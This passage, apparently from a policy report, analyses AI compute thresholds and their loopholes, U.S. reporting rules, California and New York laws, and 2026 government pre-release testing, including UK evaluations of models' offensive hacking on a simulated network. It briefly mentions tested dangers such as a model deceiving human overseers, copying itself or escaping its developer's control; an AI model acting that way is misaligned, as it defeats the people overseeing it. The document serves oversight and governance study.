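A developer can also save compute by building on a model somebody else has trained. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces examples or answers, and a smaller "student" model learns from them. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill in a far shorter training run. If the regulator counts only the student's own training, the total may stay well below 10²⁶ operations.

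In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos treat this as part of a wider problem with compute thresholds, which a developer could avoid by fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of other models, or expanding a small model into a bigger one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Pistillo and Villalobos still want to repair compute thresholds and keep them, because the thresholds remain an easy, if imperfect, way to identify models in advance.

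Distillation is a smaller problem when the same company owns both the teacher and the student. The teacher would normally cross the threshold first, and the government would learn of its abilities before the student existed. But a company could distil a competitor's model, or a foreign open-weight one, and never carry out a reportable run itself. A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used.

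### Reasoning at run time

The threshold in section 4.2(b) counts only the computing used to train a model before its release. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. It reliably does better on many tasks when given more time to reason, but the training total doesn't include that extra computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Other large developers soon copied o1's approach.

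Estimates of how much this can add differ widely. Heim and Koessler cite research from before o1 which found that changes made after pre-training could improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one at the threshold. In October 2024, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, likened o1's reasoning to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

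*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that every model could gain so much. Performance tends to level off as run-time computing increases, and getting past each plateau takes substantial research. Most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model at GPT-4's level. The paper still describes run-time reasoning as a serious challenge to compute thresholds, since it reports one case in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

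Simply adding run-time compute to the threshold would not work well. How much a model uses depends on the user, so the same model could be over the threshold for a government agency with a large budget and under it for a student. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a second, lower threshold for training compute might make the approach workable.

Regulators had not addressed run-time computing by autumn 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the American, European or British thresholds covered it. Ansari also examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. Major companies already sold technology that could support fifteen of them, but none looked adequate against a hostile state running the model on its own equipment.

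The objection has become stronger since Biden signed the order. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Within months of o1's release, OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the period in which pre-training drove progress was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue. That may go too far, because developers build their reasoning models on top of large pre-trained ones. But regulators can now infer less about what a model can do from its total training compute alone than they could in 2023.

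### Narrow models

Biden's order addressed one weakness of a single compute threshold by setting a separate one for biology. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein, generally need about 100 times less compute than general models, so they could fall below a threshold set for general models.

The lower threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, created other problems. Hooker notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that amount without appearing much more dangerous than its predecessors, and that many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for such tools, because data quality matters more and few studies have looked for scaling laws in biology. At the 2024 prices they use, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000, which many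 university laboratories could afford. The biological threshold therefore lacked one of the main advantages of the general threshold, which was that it did not affect small organisations.

The word "primarily" also created a loophole. Hooker points out that a developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and so face only the general threshold. A company could then use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on 40 per cent biological data and report nothing. A developer could also avoid the biological threshold without intending to. Galactica-120B, a general science model, can work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

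The order set a lower compute threshold only for biology. Models for writing code had none, although the order named automated hacking as one of its three dangers and Hooker finds that these models also tend to need less compute than general language models. Each additional language a model serves takes more compute, so multilingual models reach the threshold sooner without being any more dangerous.

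### How many models have passed 10²⁶

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ operations, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶. The firmer estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, based on what is known about the company's chips and training time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI labels it speculative, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below 10²⁶, at 6.4 × 10²⁵.

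xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, about a month after Trump rescinded Biden's order. On these estimates, no model that the public could use crossed the general threshold while the order was in force. That does not make the threshold useless, since the reporting duty also covered training that companies were planning. It does mean that nobody could observe how well the figure separated dangerous models from harmless ones.

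The count of two is almost certainly too low. Several entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate because their developers disclosed too little, and run-time reasoning makes it hard to infer training compute from test scores. The leading closed models of 2026 have no public estimates, so outsiders cannot count how many exceed 10²⁶.

Forecasts suggest the number of models above these compute thresholds will rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. A threshold that once applied to only one or two future models would then cover dozens, many of them well behind the leading ones.

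### Compute first, tests afterwards

The main reply to Hooker is that compute should serve only to identify models that need closer examination. Heim and Koessler propose testing the capabilities of any model that crosses the threshold and using the results to determine what safeguards its developer must adopt. They compare this to American environmental regulation, in which officials carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level.

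The harm from a badly set compute threshold depends on the duty it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the duty is only to register, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute can trigger scrutiny but should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. By this standard, Biden's order used its figures sensibly, because they triggered only reports. The 10²⁶ figure had a greater effect in the export rules of January 2025, where it helped determine which model weights needed a licence.

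Other proposals would attach far greater consequences to a compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using one to pause AI development, on the grounds that tests cannot cover every risk a new system might pose. The point about tests is fair, but compute is a weak basis for deciding which projects to pause, and a mistaken threshold would stop a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue.

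Testing only models above the compute threshold also leaves dangerous models below it undetected, though it can show that a large model is harmless and let the developer drop the extra precautions. Models below the threshold can be dangerous because they were distilled from larger ones, use extra computation to reason at run time, or specialize in a narrow field. A government that uses compute as its filter needs another way to find them, such as tips from researchers or spot checks of models that do surprisingly well on public benchmarks.

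### Moving the threshold

The usual response to technical change is to update the threshold regularly, as Biden's order required. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a smaller training run now produces the same ability. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, a growing number of covered models, and evidence that models of a given size are safe. Defences also matter, because a model with a given hacking ability does less harm if banks and hospitals repair their software faster.

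Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile, covering, for example, the top few per cent of each year's models. She would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer planning a training run could not know whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors did that year. A percentile also covers the biggest models even when none is dangerous, and it excludes last year's dangerous model once bigger ones appear.

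Another possibility is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for improvements in algorithms. It addresses the efficiency problem directly, but Heim and Koessler advise against it for now. Regulators would have to agree on a performance test on which to base the adjustment, and developers would have to reveal more of their methods.

### Thresholds on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that make AI models instead of trying to identify which models are risky. Their illustrative definition of a "covered frontier developer" is a company that spent more than $1 billion on broad AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount and type of spending could change. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and it does not represent government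 policy.

Some writers compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because a drug does not change once it is on the market. It regulates many financial firms as whole companies, because their products change constantly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. A leading AI developer is more like a bank in this respect, because it retrains its models, combines them and uses them internally before anyone outside sees them.

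A spending threshold avoids most of the counting problems. A company with a $2 billion research budget is covered whether it spends the money on pre-training, reasoning or distilling small models, and nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The rules could also address dangers that can't be seen from any single model's training compute, such as an employee sabotaging security systems, the theft of a valuable algorithm, or hundreds of small models working together.

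Thresholds based on a developer's budget have a further advantage over those based directly on capability. If a rule applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Compute thresholds share this advantage, but Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that they encourage companies to use less compute to escape scrutiny. This effect is probably minor for a reporting duty, since companies already save a great deal of money by using less compute.

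A developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and only a handful of firms could plausibly be involved. They also discuss a combined version, in which training one model above 10²⁶ operations would bring all of a developer's relevant activities under the rules. Disputes about counting would remain but matter less, since most leading developers would need to cross the threshold only once.

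The more serious weakness is that a spending threshold misses dangerous models from companies with small budgets. If a later algorithm let a firm with a $20 million budget build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the firm would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might then be inadequate, and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

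## Mandatory reporting under Biden's 2023 order

Biden's order used compute figures to determine who had to send information to the government. Section 4.2(a) required the Commerce Department to collect it, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, took on the job. BIS sent companies one mandatory survey and drafted a rule for regular reports, but Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect.

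### What companies had to report

The order's text in the Federal Register divides the duty between developers of models and holders of computing clusters. A company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showed an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from physical and cyber attack
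- who owned and who held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team testing, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. This applied to companies, individuals and other organisations, including cloud providers that never trained a model of their own.

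The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. They also had to report the results of any tests on whether it could find software flaws and write exploits for them, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself.

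These subjects only partly match the dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the deception of human overseers, all of which the interim list omits. Self-replication is on the list but not in the definition.

The order required companies to report the results of any testing they had "conducted" on the four subjects, but it did not require them to conduct any. A developer that had never tested its model's knowledge of pathogens could truthfully report that it had no results.

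Section 4.2(a) only required companies to disclose information. It set no safety standard that a model had to meet, and it gave officials no power to delay or stop a release. If a company found that its model gave novices useful help with a biological weapon, it had to report the finding and describe any safety measures it had taken, but it could release the model the next day without breaching the section. Officials could use the report to press the company for changes or prepare defences, but they would have needed some other law to block the release.

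### The survey of January 2024

Commerce's 90-day deadline for requiring reports fell on 28 January 2024. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, according to its later proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024).

BIS routinely surveys industries that matter to national defence, often at the request of the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA, on topics such as supply chains, finances and research. It used the same legal power in the AI survey to ask about training runs and red-team results.

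The public cannot see the companies' answers. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the answers were complete or changed any decision.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

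A single survey misses any model that a company plans afterwards. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require companies to notify it every quarter of the activities they planned for the following six months. The notifications would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

A developer that decided in March to begin a reportable training run in August would have to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notification covers plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and could then stop.

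A developer that decided on 20 April to train a model and began in May would not have to notify BIS until 15 July. A run just over 10²⁶ operations can take about a month on a reportable cluster, so it might finish before the government heard of it. This gap is probably small in practice, since companies usually book the chips for their largest runs well in advance.

BIS proposed asking about the three topics in section 4.2(a) of the order and added a fourth, which covered any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The notice attributes this fourth topic to the order, but the order doesn't list it. The topic was so broad that BIS could have asked about almost anything a developer did with a model.

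BIS's draft also settled some disputes about how to count compute. It would count multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total as two operations, the usual convention. "Training" would include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. But the trigger was a training "run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, and the draft did not specify whether pre-training and later fine-tuning were one run or two. Models trained mainly on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, would get a separate survey.

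BIS raised the minimum network speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters with slower connections. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Two linked sites would then count as one cluster if the network between them was fast enough, which would largely close the loophole of splitting machines between sites. BIS specified that companies must calculate computing speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds.

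BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The low end was zero because all or nearly all the models then in use fell below the compute threshold. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which costs very little compared with a training run above the threshold.

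BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive". The last question was serious because a government file describing how every leading developer guards its weights would be very useful to a thief. Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. BIS could have met that objection by changing who had to report, without changing the questions they had to answer. Comments closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election, so the Biden administration had little time to finish the rule.

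### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The reporting rule covered Americans, organisations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States. A foreign developer could still rent American machines from abroad, and BIS had proposed a separate rule for that case on 29 January 2024. That proposal, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which Trump had ordered on 19 January 2021, with the reports on AI training that Biden's order added.

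A cloud company would collect each prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet address, and use these to determine which customers were foreign. It would then verify the identity of each foreign customer and of any foreign individual who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run similar checks. If a reseller failed to do so, the American company would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

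The AI reporting duty applied when a cloud company knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability", and a company could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs. The report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed, but it would not cover the model's weights or test results, which a cloud company normally could not inspect.

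BIS defined the relevant models broadly, including large models that could aid or automate social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), denial-of-service attacks or the spread of disinformation. Almost any capable chatbot can help write a deceptive email, so which models the definition covered would have depended on technical conditions that BIS planned to publish separately, possibly including a compute threshold.

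| | Reporting rule for developers and clusters | Rule for foreign cloud customers |
|---|---|---|
| Date of proposal | 11 September 2024 | 29 January 2024 |
| Who reports | Americans and people or organisations in the United States, above the thresholds | American cloud companies and their American resellers |
| Estimated number affected | 0 to 15 | 25 to 1,837 |
| What they report | Training plans, security, weights, red-team results and clusters | The foreign customer's identity and the existence of the training run |
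| Statute | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

The upper estimate of 1,837 adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers to 25 direct providers. BIS thought most of the resellers would not be affected because they do not sell cloud computing, so the true number was probably much closer to the lower estimate.

Commerce asked for views on identity checks in 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters argued that skilled attackers would get around the checks, and others warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to foreign cloud companies. The proposal left out foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so a customer might have avoided the rule by signing up with one, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

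### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that industry could supply the military. Critics of Biden's order, many of them Republican politicians and free-market groups, argued that a law about producing enough steel or ammunition does not authorise the government to monitor the safety of commercial software. The argument has some force, because most of the public debate about the order concerned the dangers of AI models rather than their supply.

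The defence depends on section 705 of the act, which lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as needed to administer the act. The section also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A person who wilfully refuses to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Biden was not using the act's better-known powers to prioritise government orders or allocate materials.

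In the notice of its proposed rule, BIS tried to connect each group of questions to defence production. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and the government needed to know whether American companies would develop models these manufacturers could use. It needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military relied on.

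This reasoning works well for the questions on supply, reliability and security, but less well for tests of whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. BIS argued that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who use models this way, and that the test results would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures. That is a real defence interest, but similar reasoning would let BIS demand information about almost any product an enemy could misuse.

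Critics could also object that a study normally ends, whereas a company would have to file reports for as long as it stayed above the threshold. BIS described the reports as an "ongoing assessment" of the industry. The statute supports BIS on this point because it mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, none of which suggests a single questionnaire.

A court case might have depended on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. BIS's own figures are a good answer to that objection, because a confidential filing by at most 15 wealthy companies is a small burden, even if AI is an enormous subject. The companies could also have argued that the rule compelled speech in breach of the First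 Amendment, though that argument is usually weaker when the information goes confidentially to an agency.

Trump revoked the order before any court decided whether section 705 authorised the reporting duty. Based on the section's text, the government had the better case for collecting information, at least on models that defence contractors might use. The section would have been a very poor basis for requiring models to pass a test or for banning releases, because it only authorises the government to gather information. The reporting duty's modest scope was therefore probably chosen for legal as well as political reasons.

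### What ended in January 2025

Trump's Executive Order 14148, signed on his first day back in office, revoked Biden's AI order and dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda. This ended both the instruction for Commerce to require the reports and the interim thresholds.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. As published in the Federal Register, it requires reviewers to identify any action that is inconsistent with, or an obstacle to, a policy of American "global AI dominance". It does not mention the reporting rule by name. There was little need to, because a proposed rule is not binding until the agency issues a final version.

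Neither proposal seems to have been finalized. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the developers' rule as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). It still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after the order was revoked (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, 2024).

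Later summaries of Commerce's plans by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg mention neither proposal. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, published in 2026, covers dozens of pending, completed and withdrawn rules. The earlier *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists a planned rule on cloud computing, but that rule concerned services supplied by companies under the control of foreign adversaries. Both summaries cover only rules affecting international trade, so the omissions are only weak evidence, especially about the developers' rule. Commerce does not appear to have formally withdrawn either proposal, and most likely officials stopped working on them.

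The legal powers behind the proposals outlasted Biden's order. BIS traced its authority to conduct surveys to a 2012 order by Barack Obama, which delegated the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to Commerce. In principle, BIS could send AI developers another survey without a new presidential order. The identity checks for cloud customers came from Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could revive that half of the cloud rule without the reports on AI training. Since June 2026, the federal government has instead offered developers a voluntary review before release.

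### California and New York

Mandatory disclosure returned through state law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps Biden's figure of 10²⁶ operations but counts fine-tuning and other later changes as well as the original training. Developers of models above that figure have basic transparency duties. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

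A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much it used outside evaluators.

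Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety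 incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | Biden's order, section 4.2(a) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | October 2023 to January 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue |
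| Notice of planned training | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | No |

The state laws give the public much more than Biden's order did. Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and compare it with the company's conduct, and a developer that breaks its own published promises can face a penalty. But the states get less early warning. Neither state requires a company to disclose a training run it is planning or the location of its clusters, and a state emergency office is less able than a federal security agency to judge a secret finding about biological weapons. The revenue condition also means that a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and avoid most of the duties.

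### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order describes state regulation as a "patchwork" of 50 regimes that is hardest on start-ups, and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits, federal money and possible new federal rules (Federal Register, 2025).

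The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment, which makes SB 53 and the RAISE Act obvious candidates. States on the list would lose access to certain broadband funds, as far as federal law allows, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.

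Section 6 comes closest to replacing the reporting requirement that Trump revoked in January. Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, the Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order does not specify what developers would disclose, or to whom. The commission's authority to adopt such a standard is also doubtful, because Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, which do not include training a model.

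The order directs the task force to argue that some state laws conflict with existing federal regulations, but hardly any of those regulations cover frontier models. If BIS had finished its reporting rule, federal lawyers could at least have argued that the states were interfering with a national system. They can also argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023 when it upheld California's restrictions on pork from out-of-state farms. A First Amendment challenge looks stronger against a duty to publish risk assessments than it would have been against Biden's confidential reports.

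The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The order remains in force, but it does not suspend any state law, and being on Commerce's list would not invalidate a law. SB 53 continues to bind developers unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it, and the same will be true of the RAISE Act from January.

A federal statute is the surest way to displace both laws. In the order, Trump told his advisers to draft one that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchases and use of AI. Frontier safety is not among the listed exceptions.

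## Classified benchmarks and voluntary review before release

Biden's reporting rules would have required developers to tell the government what they found in their own tests. Under section 3 of Trump's June 2026 order, government agencies test models themselves before release if the developer agrees. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to build the tests and write the procedure.

### Section 3, step by step

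The White House's published order puts three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Their first task is to build a classified benchmarking process, made up of secret tests of how well a model can hack. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult CISA and several White House advisers. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold, but lawyers and think tanks generally take it to include the decision on each model. On that reading, the director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority because no outside expert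 could catch a mistake.

A developer enters the process by asking the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, aiming to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. A developer that wants to give a group of banks access on 1 October could give officials the model on 1 September. The order does not specify when anyone else may use the model or whether officials must give up their access on 1 October. It also sets no minimum period, so three days of government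 access would fit the text as well as 30.

Just Security warns that the government and a developer could restrict a model to a few partners indefinitely. The text permits this, but developers have a strong commercial reason to resist it, because a model with so few users will usually earn less.

Before the order, developers alone chose their early users. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations and announced an expansion to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. The order gives the government a say in who gets early access but sets no criteria for choosing them.

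### The licensing clause and the cut from 90 days

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An official therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for blocking a release. But the clause does not stop an official from using another law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the clause. The clause's wording covers only section 3, though the export controls were hard to reconcile with its purpose.

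The government also gave up very little by including the clause, since, as Just Security notes, the order cites no statute that could support a licensing system. A developer would struggle to enforce the clause in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. Mondaq calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and describes it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump had already called off one signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation.

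Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its successor was in use by 12 June, 66 days later. If officials had started a 90-day review of Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, they would still have been testing it when the newer model came out.

### Earlier testing agreements

The government already had a way to test models before release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities.

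On 5 May 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the order, CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before release and research on AI security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Evaluators can then measure a model's hacking skill without its refusals lowering the score.

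The Congressional Research Service notes two weaknesses in the first agreements: they did not provide for public transparency, and they left out other frontier developers. The May agreements partly fixed the second weakness.

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided AI testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute became AI developers' main government contact and led voluntary, unclassified tests for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden directed the NSA to develop classified tests of offensive hacking, and the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to develop tests of nuclear and radiological risk.

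Trump's June order builds on the NSA's share of that work. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is now one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one significant, partly because foreign developers may hesitate to share their models with US intelligence. Their own governments might also object.

### From a score to a threshold

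The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* views section 3 favourably, arguing that a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous is a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order provided. This is plausible if the benchmark works, but nobody outside the process can check whether the American one does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, publishes enough about its own tests to show what can go wrong.

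AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it can copy sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps fall into nine milestones and that the model works with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools.

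An evaluator must first decide whether to count finished attacks or completed steps. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, never finished but averaged 16 steps. Both models fall below a threshold of 50 per cent of attacks finished. If the threshold is 50 per cent of steps, Mythos Preview passes with 69 per cent and Opus 4.6 is exactly at the threshold. Finished attacks are better evidence that a model can work alone, but steps give an earlier warning because a model's average can rise for months before it finishes an attack.

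The evaluator must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means giving a model the tools, instructions and time it needs to show its full ability. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on the simulated network, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. An agency that stopped at 10 million would record a lower score for the same model.

AISI sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it gives each model only 2.5 million tokens on a separate set of shorter hacking tasks so that results stay comparable over the years. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time. A fixed limit is sensible for measuring a trend but risky for deciding whether a model is dangerous,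 because a well-funded attacker will not stop at 2.5 million tokens.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. AISI used a simple scaffold for its shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* instead reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best. This method suits a safety threshold better because an attacker can also try several scaffolds and use the best one.

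Whether a model meets the threshold also depends on which version is assessed. Epoch AI traces much of the public disagreement over Mythos Preview to the existence of two versions, an early one about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one from April. A developer could ask the NSA about an early version, learn that it falls below the threshold, and then improve it through further training. Section 3 does not specify when the developer should ask again.

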